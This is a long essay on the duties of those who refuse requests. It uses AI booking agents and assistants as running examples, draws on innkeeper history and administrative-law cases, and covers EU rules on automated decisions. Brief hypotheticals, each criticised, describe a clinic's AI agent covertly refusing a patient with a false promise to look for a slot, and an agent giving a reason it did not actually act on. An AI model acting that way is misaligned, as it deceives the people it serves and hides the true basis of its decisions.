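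Historians disagree about why innkeepers had this duty, and the answer affects which modern gatekeepers resemble them. In the early 1900s the legal scholar Bruce Wyman traced it to monopoly. Bogen (1996), in *The Innkeeper's Tale*, replies that the duty was well established by the start of the seventeenth century, when judges were debating whether there were too many inns. He also rejects the idea that an innkeeper who opens to the public promises to serve everyone, because the innkeeper has only invited people to ask for service. He attributes the duty to fear of crime. Courts made innkeepers liable for goods stolen from their guests, and the duty to serve supported that liability. Roman law suggests how, because it let an innkeeper ask guests to give up their protection against theft and turn away those who wouldn't.

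If the duty came from monopoly, a clinic with four competitors nearby owes its patients little. If Bogen is right, the precedent is better suited to protecting people who have to entrust themselves to a gatekeeper, as patients do however many clinics there are. Neither explanation supports a duty to the stranger who wants half an hour with the scientist. An essay in Public Discourse (2022) argues that the common law never required every business open to the public to serve all comers. It assigns different duties to purely private property, public accommodations, common carriers and public monopolies. So private ownership has never been a complete excuse for refusing service, but the old cases offer no agreed test for a new trade such as running an AI assistant.

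### The agent, the operator or the developer

If the clinic's agent covertly refuses Chidi by promising to look for a Friday slot and never looking, someone has failed him, but it isn't obvious who.

The agent itself might owe the duty. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for its failures. Askell and colleagues write as though Claude can at least act for moral reasons, since they want it to have good values and to act as a conscientious objector if Anthropic asks it to do wrong. If the clinic's agent is a moral agent, Chidi has a complaint against it whatever the clinic told it to do.

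The objection is that only moral agents can owe anything, and an AI system isn't one. A lift that sticks between floors hasn't wronged its passengers. Whether today's AI systems are moral agents is disputed, but holding one to a duty would be awkward either way. The clinic's AI agent has no money to compensate Chidi, may keep no memory of him, and will be replaced when the clinic changes supplier.

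Chidi loses little if the objection is right. The clinic chose to have software answer its patients, so the clinic can owe him notice, reasons and a second look, and use the agent to provide them. It can owe him these even if it neither intended nor foresaw what the agent did. In a London case of 1345 that Bogen recounts, William Beaubek's strongbox disappeared from his room at an inn. The innkeeper, John of Waltham, said he suspected Roger, the inn's brewer. The court found that John's employees had taken the goods and ordered John to pay, without Beaubek having to find Roger first. A clinic could likewise answer for its agent's false promise without anyone settling whether the agent is a moral agent.

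Some things are harder to preserve if the agent itself has no duties. If no member of staff ever learns of Chidi's request, it is hard to say that anyone at the clinic has listened to him, which was the point of the argument from respect. There may also be nobody to hold the duty, for instance when a firm closes and leaves its agent answering messages. And a human clerk whose manager orders him to lie has his own duty not to, whereas an agent without duties protects Chidi in this way only if its developer has trained it to refuse.

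That last gap is a problem for the view that the operator alone owes the duty and the agent performs it as a clerk would. The view otherwise fits the clinic well, because the clinic holds the referrals, wrote the rule about urgent cases and can move a booking. But Askell and colleagues compare the operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency whose standards of conduct take precedence over the owner's instructions. A clerk on those terms answers to both the agency and the owner. The clinic also can't retrain the model and may not be able to find out why the model mistook Chidi's need for a preference.

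The remaining position is that the developer and operator share the duty. Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic is ultimately responsible for Claude, and that operators who accept its usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. They also say that users have some entitlements that operators can't override. This is a reasonable start, but Chidi still wouldn't know whom to call.

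It would help to divide the duty according to what each organisation controls. The clinic would answer for its booking rule, its files and its appeals, and the developer for tendencies in the model that the clinic couldn't detect or change. The students whose English puts off hundreds of agents would have to turn to the developer, because no single scientist could see the pattern. When the researcher uses an assistant on the developer's own website, the developer is also the operator and owes the whole duty. However, when two organisations share the duty, each can send a refused person to the other.

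### A loan refused through the post office

An Italian case shows how this happens, although nobody found that a machine had made the decision. *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026) describes an employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, who applied for a Deutsche Bank loan through a staff portal. The bank refused her. According to her complaint, it also entered her net income and existing financial commitments on a platform where Poste staff could read them. The bank's privacy notice had said that it would send Poste only the outcome, for Poste to pass on.

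The companies' contracts named each of them as the other's processor, a firm that handles personal data on another's behalf. A controller decides for itself why and how to use the data. In October 2026 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, based its assessment on what the companies actually did rather than on their contracts. Help Consumatori's *Prestiti BancoPosta, il Garante Privacy sanziona Poste Italiane* quotes its finding that both had acted as independent controllers. Poste collected applications and chose the most suitable product, while the bank assessed creditworthiness and made the final decision on its own.

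The Garante fined Poste €48,000 for not properly informing applicants about who received their data, and the bank €33,000 for not correctly identifying Poste's role in its notice. Poste had defended its short notice by citing "privacy fatigue", the idea that people tire of reading privacy notices. The Garante replied that brevity can't justify leaving out essentials. The same reply would apply to a booking agent that kept its messages short and friendly by never saying who made the decision.

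*Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds*, a November 2026 research note from Contestability, explains why this matters to someone who wants to object. According to the bank, applicants hear only the final outcome, from Poste, and see none of the credit analysis. An applicant who knows only about Poste will therefore send her questions to the company that didn't decide. Rijo reports that the woman in this case instead complained only about the bank, and that the Garante's staff had to ask whether she wanted to include Poste. The decisions came two years and nine months after her complaint, and by then both companies had deleted her data at her request. An applicant who wanted to dispute the refusal itself would have needed that data.

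The case is narrow because, as Contestability points out, the Garante's findings concern privacy notices, and it didn't assess whether the bank had given adequate reasons. The case still offers a lesson for the clinic, where the company that sells the booking agent and the company that trained the model may both be responsible for what Chidi hears as one voice on the phone. Contracts between them can settle who pays for a mistake, but shouldn't limit whom Chidi may ask. The simplest arrangement is for the clinic to answer him in every case and take up any fault in the model with its suppliers, just as John of Waltham had to pay Beaubek and deal with Roger himself.

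### People the agent doesn't work for

Chidi is at least a user of the clinic's agent. The student who writes to the scientist is an outsider, and the scientist's agent has no duty to take his side. Askell and colleagues distinguish people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should only take into account. In one of their examples, Claude translates for one speaker, and the other speaker is not its principal, but Claude should still care about that person's wellbeing.

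In the student's case, the honesty they ask of Claude in a negotiation would mean that the agent doesn't claim the scientist is abroad when she is in her office. The consideration they also ask for might mean refusing quickly, so that he can write to someone else. Neither would entitle him to her reasons, which may be private, or to an agent that argues for him. But an agent can pass on a request accurately without arguing for it. If the scientist relies on the agent's summaries and it reduces a careful question about her data to "student wants career advice", it has misrepresented him to the only person who could agree to his request.

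The scientist's doctoral student is also an outsider to the agent, but has a claim on the scientist. Suppose the scientist tells the agent to turn away all students until the end of the month, forgetting that a thesis is due. An agent that obeyed literally would serve her badly. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a principal's deeper objectives as well as the immediate instruction, and to ask when an instruction is truly ambiguous. Presumably the scientist wants to keep her obligations, so the agent should check with her before refusing. In this case, the agent's loyalty to the scientist is enough to protect the student. If the scientist replies that the thesis can wait until spring, the agent can tell the student so, but it can't take over the scientist's duty to read the thesis.

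### A higher standard for machines?

If a receptionist had given Ada the same three-week wait, she might have accepted it without an explanation, so it seems odd to demand more from software. In *A Legal and Technical Assessment of the Rights to Information*, Bringas Colmenarejo (2025) asks why European data protection law requires explanations of automated decisions but not of equivalent human ones. Her thesis pays particular attention to the complexity that automation adds and to its lack of neutrality. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard against writers who think it is hardly ever justified. They argue that two kinds of situation call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

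The first argument for holding AI systems and human staff to the same standard is that Ada waits three weeks and needs to know why, whether a person or an AI made the booking. People also give poor accounts of their own decisions. A receptionist who delayed her appointment because he disliked her tone may sincerely say that the diary was full. A higher standard for machines could also leave patients worse off. A clinic might keep an erratic receptionist because a more accurate AI agent required more paperwork, or have staff approve every booking without reading it so that it counted as a human decision.

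On the other hand, a mistake in a widely used model affects far more people than a mistake by one receptionist. Ada has also spent her life learning to judge whether a person is being evasive, and much of that experience doesn't help with an agent that sounds equally sure of everything. She can often anticipate the mistakes her colleagues, friends and doctors make, but a model may go wrong because of a detail that no person would have noticed.

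These points support asking for more evidence from machines, but they don't show that Ada is entitled to less from a receptionist. The clinic should test whether its agent's explanations are accurate before relying on them, because the agent may fail in unfamiliar ways. The clinic owes Ada a true explanation whether the agent or a receptionist refuses her request.

A single standard can also require more of machines in practice, if each gatekeeper must do what it can without too much burden. A receptionist with a queue at the desk may have no time to write to every patient who missed a slot, but an agent can do so in seconds. Similarly, the scientist could once leave strangers' messages unanswered because replying would have taken her whole morning, but with an agent she no longer has that excuse. She may still prefer silence, since a polite refusal often brings a second request, which may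 also come from an agent.

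## What does administrative law demand of an official who says no?

Administrative law governs how public officials use their powers. Judges have often had to decide what a welfare office, a licensing board or a housing authority owes the people it turns down, and the office usually argues that it lacks the resources for more procedure. The clinic with one slot on Friday has the same shortage on a smaller scale.

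### A hearing before the money stops

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, meaning fair procedure. In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who thought someone no longer qualified for welfare would discuss the doubts with the recipient and then recommend stopping the payments. The recipient got a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. The recipient could send that official a written statement but couldn't meet the official in person. A full hearing came only after the payments had stopped, and anyone who won received the missed payments.

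The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), accepted the city's letter and seven days' notice but held that the city also had to offer a hearing before it stopped welfare payments. Recipients had to be able to put their case in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they could find one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision. The justices thought a written statement inadequate because many recipients couldn't write effectively. They also didn't trust the caseworker to present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient. A booking agent that misreads Chidi's message and then summarises his complaint for the clinic's staff is in much the same position as that caseworker.

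The main argument was that a wrongly refused contractor can usually survive until an appeal, but a person on welfare may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone looking for food has little time to fight a bureaucracy.

Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible, and that nobody could tell from the Court's weighing of interests what the next case would require. He also predicted that officials would investigate new applicants for longer before paying them anything, so protecting current recipients would delay help for people still applying.

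### Putting a price on procedure

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to say that he no longer seemed to be disabled. He replied in writing, and the agency stopped his benefits. He could have a full hearing later, but people in his position waited more than a year for the result.

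The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), held that he had received enough procedure. To reach that answer, the justices set out three factors that American courts still use:

- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of any extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that extra safeguards would take.

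Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits didn't depend on poverty, so the Court assumed that most recipients could manage for a while without them. Decisions about disability depended mainly on written medical reports rather than on witnesses' credibility. Hearings for everyone would be expensive, partly because people would keep drawing benefits until their hearing.

The justices put no numbers into their test, but an example shows how it might work. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 applications a year, and 6% of the refusals are wrong. A new procedure would cut that to 4%, so 200 fewer people would be wrongly refused. If each wrong refusal costs the person £500, the procedure prevents £100,000 of losses a year, or £10 per case. The office should adopt the procedure if it costs less than £10 per case.

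The calculation depends on error rates that may be unknown. In Eldridge's case the parties cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6% because they used different totals. If 500 of the 10,000 people appeal and 290 win, officials have reversed 58% of the appealed decisions but only 2.9% of all decisions. Neither figure gives the true error rate, since some of the 9,500 who didn't appeal may also have had a good case. The U.S. Supreme Court added that appellants could submit new evidence, so a reversal didn't always show that the first decision was careless.

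An average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. The 200 errors that the procedure prevents would still cost £100,000 if 190 people lost £50 each and ten lost £9,050 each, but a careful office would want to find those ten. The majority wrote that courts should shape procedure around the general run of cases. Justice Brennan's dissent notes that a lender foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, their furniture was repossessed, and the couple and their children had to sleep in one bed.

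The sum also treats an explanation as worth nothing to someone the office was right to refuse. If each of the 10,000 people valued being heard and told why at £2, the £12 procedure would break even. Setting that value at zero seems worse than estimating it, though people who believe that a refused person is owed an answer out of respect would object to putting any price on it.

Scarcity also reduces the value of correcting mistakes. If every eligible person can have a benefit, correcting a wrongful refusal helps one person at a small cost to the budget, but when the clinic corrects a mistake about Friday's slot, someone else loses it. Suppose the person who loses the slot is £300 worse off and the person who gains it is £500 better off. Each correction is then worth only £200, so the procedure can cost at most £4 a case, and even the £8 version is too expensive. Competing claims therefore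 weaken the financial case for reviewing decisions afterwards and strengthen the case for getting them right beforehand.

### Losing something and asking for something

The New York recipients and Eldridge were losing payments they already had. Ada and Chidi never had a Friday slot, and courts have given much less protection to people in that position.

David Roth taught political science at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract. The university told him without explanation that it wouldn't rehire him, and he believed it was punishing him for criticising the administration. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution gave him no right to reasons or a hearing. He needed a property interest in the job, which requires "a legitimate claim of entitlement" and not just a need, a desire or a one-sided expectation. That resembles the difference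 between a claim and a want, except that the judges looked for the entitlement only in existing rules and understandings. Roth's contract promised nothing after 30 June. By the same reasoning, Chidi's duties as a carer would count only if the clinic's rules gave carers some priority.

English law made a similar distinction in *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978). McInnes had applied repeatedly to the British Boxing Board of Control for a licence to manage boxers, and wanted a hearing and advance warning of anything that counted against him. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, distinguished between people whose licence is being revoked, people applying for one, and people with a legitimate expectation of success, such as those seeking a renewal. McInnes was only an applicant, so the board didn't have to give him reasons or a hearing, though it did have to decide honestly and without bias or caprice.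 Another High Court judge approved the decision in *Cowley v Heartley* (1986).

The distinction between taking something away and refusing to grant it has some merit. People plan their lives around what they have, so taking it away usually does more damage. Revoking a licence often implies that the holder did something wrong, while turning down an applicant need not. There can also be a great many applicants, as in the example of the scientist with 300 messages from students.

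But the distinction doesn't match need well. A destitute family is just as hungry when its first welfare application fails as when its payments stop. Ada would wait the same three weeks whether the clinic never gave her the Friday appointment or gave it to her and then moved her to make room for Ben, although in the second case she may also have arranged her day around it. An office also controls how much entitlement it creates. Applicants who meet detailed rules can say they are entitled to the benefit, but they can't say so if the office leaves everything to its staff's discretion. A clinic that gave its agent no booking rule would therefore owe its patients the least, even though they would be the most exposed to arbitrary refusals.

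Justice Marshall would have gone much further in Roth's case. He thought that every applicant for a government job was entitled to it unless the government could give a reason for saying no. He answered the objection that this would overwhelm officials by saying that it isn't burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist, and that few unsuccessful applicants would ask for them. His prediction that few would ask is less safe now that an applicant's AI agent can ask every time.

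Some American courts have extended due process to applicants. In 1977 Margaret Ressler, a tenant in Anchorage, asked her landlord's office about a federal rent subsidy. An employee told her that none was available and that the office would let her know if that changed. She got no application form and no place on a waiting list. The record suggested that as many as seventeen subsidised leases were unallocated over the next few months. In *Ressler v. Pierce* (1982), the Ninth Circuit held that she was entitled to due process, because federal rules closely limited the landlord's choice of tenants and Congress had created the programme for people like her. But the court gave an applicant's interest less weight than a current recipient's. The US Supreme Court remarked in *Lyng v. Payne* (1986) that it had never held that applicants have a protected entitlement.

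The Ninth Circuit's approach is easier to defend than Roth's. Whether someone already has a benefit can reasonably affect how much procedure they get, but it is a poor test of whether they get any. The trial judge in Ressler's case, von der Heydt, had ordered landlords to send rejected applicants the specific reasons in writing within 15 days (*Memorandum and Order*, 1980). He had also refused to let a supervisor on the landlord's staff hear the appeal, because the supervisor was probably too close to whoever made the decision. The Ninth Circuit changed some of the procedures he had ordered, but his concern about the supervisor also applies to the clinic, whose staff may be reluctant to overrule a system their manager has just bought.

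### When rivals want the same thing

In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a radio station in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Two months later the Ashbacker company asked to move its station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, concluded that the stations would interfere intolerably with each other. In June it granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and, on the same day, promised Ashbacker a hearing.

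The Communications Act of 1934 allowed the Federal Communications Commission to grant a licence without a hearing, but required a hearing before it refused an application. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), held that granting one of two incompatible applications before hearing the other made the loser's hearing "an empty thing". Ashbacker would have had to displace a company that already held the frequency instead of competing for a free one.

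Justice Frankfurter dissented. The Commission had examined both applications and found a good case for one of them, and he didn't think judges should force it to behave like a court when Congress had chosen a more flexible procedure. The majority based the right to a hearing on the statute and didn't say that rivals must always have a joint hearing.

Even so, the reasoning applies closely to the clinic. If the agent books Ben and only then asks Ada whether her symptoms have changed, she has to persuade someone to take a slot away from a patient who is relying on it. Asking her before booking anyone takes one message. The agent does need a deadline for new requests, or nobody would ever get Friday's slot. The justices noticed that the Commission apparently had no such deadline for rival applications. The agent also needs a way to act at once when delay would be dangerous, and Frankfurter's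 defence of flexibility has more force in those cases.

An agency that hears every applicant still has to decide whom to accept. In the 1960s the New York City Housing Authority received about 90,000 applications a year and had room for about 10,000 families. In *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority*, decided by the Second Circuit in 1968, 31 applicants alleged that the Authority didn't publish most of its admission rules, process applications in order or keep a waiting list. Applications expired after two years, they said, and renewing one brought no credit for time already waited. They also said that many applications went unread, that some of the 31 had first applied in 1961, and that none had been told in writing whether they qualified.

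The Authority asked the court to throw out the case. Birath explains in *Judicial Review of Public Housing Admissions* that the court refused because due process requires a public body to choose among applicants by "ascertainable standards", meaning criteria that people can find out. The court ruled only that the complaint could proceed and hadn't yet decided whether the accusations were true. It also held that if the standards leave many applicants equally qualified, the Authority must choose among them in some reasonable way, such as by lot or in order of application. Hays, dissenting in *James Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority*, thought that complaints about unpublished rules and lost places in a queue hardly raised a constitutional question.

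The Authority now works much as the court suggested. *Chapter 4* of NYCHA's current guidance ranks applicants by preference and priority, then by date of application. The clinic's rule has the same structure, with urgent cases first and then everyone else in order.

A queue favours people who can apply early, so guidance from HUD, the US housing department, requires landlords who don't use a lottery to make allowances for people whose disabilities prevent this. A lottery doesn't reward speed, but the odds can be discouraging. *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing* reports that 1 applicant in 592 succeeded in the latest New York lotteries for one kind of subsidised housing. If some patients have AI agents that apply within a second of a slot opening, a patient's place in the queue will depend mostly on whether they have an agent, and the clinic will have a better reason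 to draw lots.

### Waiting, and jumping the queue

US federal law lets a court order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed. The usual test comes from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (TRAC, 1984). Judges begin with a "rule of reason" and consider any timetable Congress has set. They tolerate less delay when it affects health and welfare than when it affects business. They also consider how the delay harms the people waiting, and whether speeding up one matter would hold up others of equal or greater importance. An agency can lose even if it has done nothing improper. But *In Re Monroe Communications Corporation* (1988) describes a court order as an extraordinary remedy, suitable only when the delay is egregious.

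*In re Barr Laboratories* (1991) shows why a court may not order an agency to act faster, even when its unlawful delay is plainly hurting people. The Food and Drug Administration had 180 days by law to decide on applications from Barr, a generic drug maker, but was taking much longer. The judges agreed that the agency was breaking the law but refused to order it to hurry, because moving Barr to the front would only move other companies back. Suppose an agency has five applications, each taking a month. If the last applicant wins a court order and goes first, it gains four months and the other four lose a month each, so the total wait stays the same.

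The D.C. Circuit (2003) considered a similar queue in a case about the Mashpee tribe's petition for federal recognition. In August 2001 ten petitions were ready for active consideration, and six had been waiting at least five years. Government auditors estimated that clearing the petitions could take 15 years. A trial judge ordered officials to start on Mashpee's petition immediately, but the appeals court set the order aside because the judge had paid too little attention to the other petitioners waiting. *Agency Delay*, a legal commentary, explains that if an agency lacks the resources for all its work, a court can speed up one case only by taking resources from others that may be just as urgent.

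Courts can use a different remedy when the agency owes something that takes little work. In 2002, the D.C. Circuit sent a set of telephone rules back to the FCC so that the agency could state their legal basis. Six years later the FCC still hadn't done so, and the court ordered it to state that basis by a fixed date or lose the rules (D.C. Circuit, 2008).

Gavoor and Platt (2025) call the TRAC factors malleable and increasingly ineffective. They propose that courts examine the agency's operations and the deadlines Congress has set in a more structured way. That might help judges distinguish an agency that can't keep up from one that isn't trying.

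For the clinic, these cases show the risk of rewarding repeated complaints. If Ada can get an earlier scan by having her agent complain every hour, quieter patients will wait longer. She should be able to show that her place in the queue is wrong, for example because her symptoms have worsened, but persistence alone shouldn't move her up. The argument from Barr is weaker when people are waiting for their files to be read, because software, unlike a human reviewer, can read all of them on the same afternoon. A clinic that takes three weeks to let an agent read a referral can't justify the delay by citing the other referrals.

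### Reasons

Section 555(e) of the US Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies work, requires an agency to give prompt notice when it denies a written request made in connection with one of its proceedings. The agency must also briefly state its grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. These duties cover some requests for things nobody is entitled to, so an applicant who would fail Roth's test may still get a sentence or two of explanation. The statute doesn't require much detail, and "A more urgent patient needed the slot" would probably be enough.

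The reasons an agency gives must also be the ones it acted on. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares, had stopped some company managers from converting shares they bought during a reorganisation, because it thought earlier court decisions required this. The US Supreme Court found that they didn't, and refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission hadn't relied on. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own experience, and won in 1947. The managers gained only an honest account of why they had lost. But if lawyers could supply better reasons afterwards, agencies would have little incentive to have good reasons when they decide.

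If the clinic's agent picks Ben because his message came last, but cites urgency when Ada asks why, it is defending its decision with a reason it didn't act on, which *Chenery* forbids an agency's lawyers to do.

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but courts often find one in particular circumstances. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of prisons, had set the minimum time they had to serve. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that before deciding, he had to tell them at least the gist of the judges' advice and let them make their case, and that he had to explain any departure from that advice. Lord Mustill reasoned, in part, that a prisoner who doesn't know the reasons can't tell whether the minister made an error that a court could correct.

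Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is broader. It gives every person a right to have their affairs handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. The administration must hear them before making an individual decision that would harm them, give them access to their own file, and give reasons for its decisions. However, the article binds the EU's own institutions and agencies, so it does not cover a private clinic or a scientist's diary.

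### Consistency

The law on consistency is weaker than the law on reasons. American courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious, and a decision can fail that test if the agency treats two similar applicants differently without explaining why. An agency may change its policy, but under *FCC v. Fox* (2009) it must show that it knows it is doing so. An official can therefore refuse a request like one that another official granted last month, provided the agency has a good reason and states it.

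The UK Supreme Court considered a harder case in *R (Gallaher Group) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018). The competition authority of the time had offered several tobacco companies and retailers reduced penalties if they settled. It assured one of them that the company would benefit if others later won an appeal. When others did win, the authority repaid that company's penalty. Gallaher and another company that had settled asked for the same treatment. The authority refused because it had never given them the assurance and thought giving it to anyone had been a mistake.

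The court sided with the authority. Lord Carnwath said that English law has no separate principle of equal treatment by public bodies. Consistency is generally desirable, but a court will step in only if the difference in treatment is irrational or breaks some other rule, such as the protection of legitimate expectations. An authority that has made one mistake in someone's favour need not repeat it for everybody, which is sensible when repeating it would be expensive or harmful. So if the clinic's agent wrongly gives one routine patient an urgent slot, Ada can't demand one too. She can still ask how the mistake happened and whether anyone has corrected it for the next patient.

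### Two official algorithms

Courts have applied these ideas to software without new principles, and separately from the statutes on data protection and AI. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho, which used a formula to set each person's yearly budget for care at home. Many budgets fell sharply in 2011. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. When the plaintiffs' experts examined it, they found that officials had built it from a small and unreliable set of records after discarding many others as incomplete. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. He also found that the notices didn't give people enough information to challenge their budgets, and that some people needed a suitable representative because they couldn't argue their own case.

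*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned scores that a private company calculated from pupils' test results. The school district used them in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The company kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. The judge let their due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether the district was dismissing them over a mistake. He rejected a separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use at all. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

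In Houston, each teacher's score also depended on the others'. The district admitted that correcting one score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's, so it didn't promptly fix errors it knew about. A booking system has the same problem if moving Ada forward shifts forty other patients. It needs a way to correct one decision without reopening the rest, such as keeping a few slots in reserve.

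The teachers and the people in Idaho all risked losing something they already had, so neither case settles what an applicant could demand from the same software.

### Could AI make official decisions better?

Human officials don't set a high standard to beat. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences in the cases can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. In mass adjudication, where officials decide thousands of similar claims under pressure, a system that compared each draft decision with earlier ones could at least alert a judge when colleagues usually decide otherwise. It could also check that the reasons address the evidence. The US Social Security Administration has for some years used software to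 check draft disability decisions for likely errors, while leaving the decision to a person.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that earlier technologies made government more capable but harder for courts and legislators to oversee, whereas AI could help outsiders follow and check an agency's reasoning. It proposes that agencies keep a file on each model's purpose, tests and versions, that a major change to a model trigger new procedure, and that courts defer more readily to agencies whose systems can be audited.

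The three factors from Eldridge's case suggest where this could help most. If an AI system can give every refused person a specific explanation for a few pence, the benefit of £10 a case in the invented figures easily exceeds the cost. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because it depends on whether people can use the explanation. Human review would cost the same as now, unless AI could pick out the refusals most likely to be wrong and send reviewers to those first.

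There are two reasons for caution about AI in mass adjudication. First, an overall error rate can hide a mistake that a model makes repeatedly. Two offices could each be wrong in 4% of their refusals, but one office's errors might be spread across all kinds of applicant while nearly all of the other's affect carers. The second office would be much more unjust despite having the same error rate. Second, a system that writes well could make poor decisions harder to notice. Many overworked officials now write thin, formulaic reasons, and an appeal judge can see that something is missing. If software turned the same weak decision into three careful paragraphs, the judge might not look further. The best use of AI is therefore to check decisions, at least until agencies can test whether the reasons it writes are the ones that determined the outcome.

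### What carries over, and what depends on the state

Parts of this law exist because government has unusual powers. A state can tax people, imprison them and leave them with nowhere else to apply, so it must show that it acts within the law. The constitutional right to a hearing generally binds only public bodies, and it protects entitlements that the state's own rules have created. Judges defer to agencies because a legislature gave them their task, so a company that trains a model can't claim the same deference for its choices.

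The landlord in Ressler's case was private, but he had to treat applicants much as an official would because he was distributing a public benefit under detailed public rules. A clinic that books scans for a public health service may well have the same duty, and if so, it keeps that duty when it uses an AI agent to handle the booking.

Other parts of the law are sensible rules for anyone dividing up scarce things. The clinic's agent should hear all the current requests before it gives anyone the slot. It should choose by criteria that patients can find out, and settle ties by lot or by order of application. Patients who complain shouldn't move ahead of those who don't unless they have shown a mistake. When the agent refuses a request, it should do so promptly and briefly give its actual reason.

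Little of this applies to the scientist's agent. The student who wants half an hour is in Roth's position. The scientist's doctoral student is closer to the New York recipients, because he would lose supervision he already has and relies on.

The nearest precedents for an assistant refusing a researcher's question about a pathogen involve emergencies. American courts have long let officials seize spoiled food or mislabelled medicine before holding a hearing, because the public could be harmed in the meantime. The assistant may likewise refuse before the researcher has had a chance to prove anything. But the owner of the seized food eventually got a hearing, and most assistants offer nothing comparable.

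## What does the law demand when a machine refuses?

The constitutional right to a hearing does not protect Ada and Chidi if their clinic is private. Several other laws apply to companies as well as public offices, but each covers only certain refusals, such as a refusal of credit or a serious decision that software makes alone.

### Decisions that software makes alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to almost any organisation that handles information about people. Its Article 22 restricts automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three conditions for the article to apply: there is a decision, software makes it alone, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. Automatically refusing an online credit application is one of the regulation's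 examples of a similarly significant effect.

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every result, because European regulators' guidelines require more than "a token review". If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

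The clinic's agent makes bookings without human involvement, so the main question is how much a booking affects the patient. The same guidelines treat decisions that affect access to health services as significant. Chidi has a good case because he got no scan. Ada's is weaker, since she is waiting three weeks for something routine. The clinic also faces a stricter rule because its agent reads medical referrals. Software may use health data to make such decisions only with the patient's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

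When one company scores a person and another refuses that person, the companies have argued about which of them made the decision. A lender turned down a German applicant after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. By the same reasoning, if a software company ranks the clinic's patients and the staff nearly always follow the ranking, that company may owe Chidi an explanation too.

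In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under these rules. The French authority, CNIL, received the original complaint from more than 170 drivers and describes the case in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found that Uber's software, with no human involved, suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The effect was significant because a blocked driver can't earn money through Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that the incidents date from 2018 to 2022, that Uber also told drivers too little about the automated decisions, and that the company has appealed. Uber disputes a central finding and maintains that it never automated permanent removals, according to a report carried by Euronext.

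### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian customer, whom the courts call CK, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her too great a risk. She complained to Austria's data protection authority. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and the authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it.

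*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how little that order achieved. The company went to court, claiming its method was a trade secret. It had told CK it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Austrian court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand her score. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but officials decided the company had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling.

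CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what she needed. The expert said CK needed her personal data, the formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have produced the same value. The expert also said the company should give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the company had given CK suggested that her credit was very good, while the company had actually judged that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

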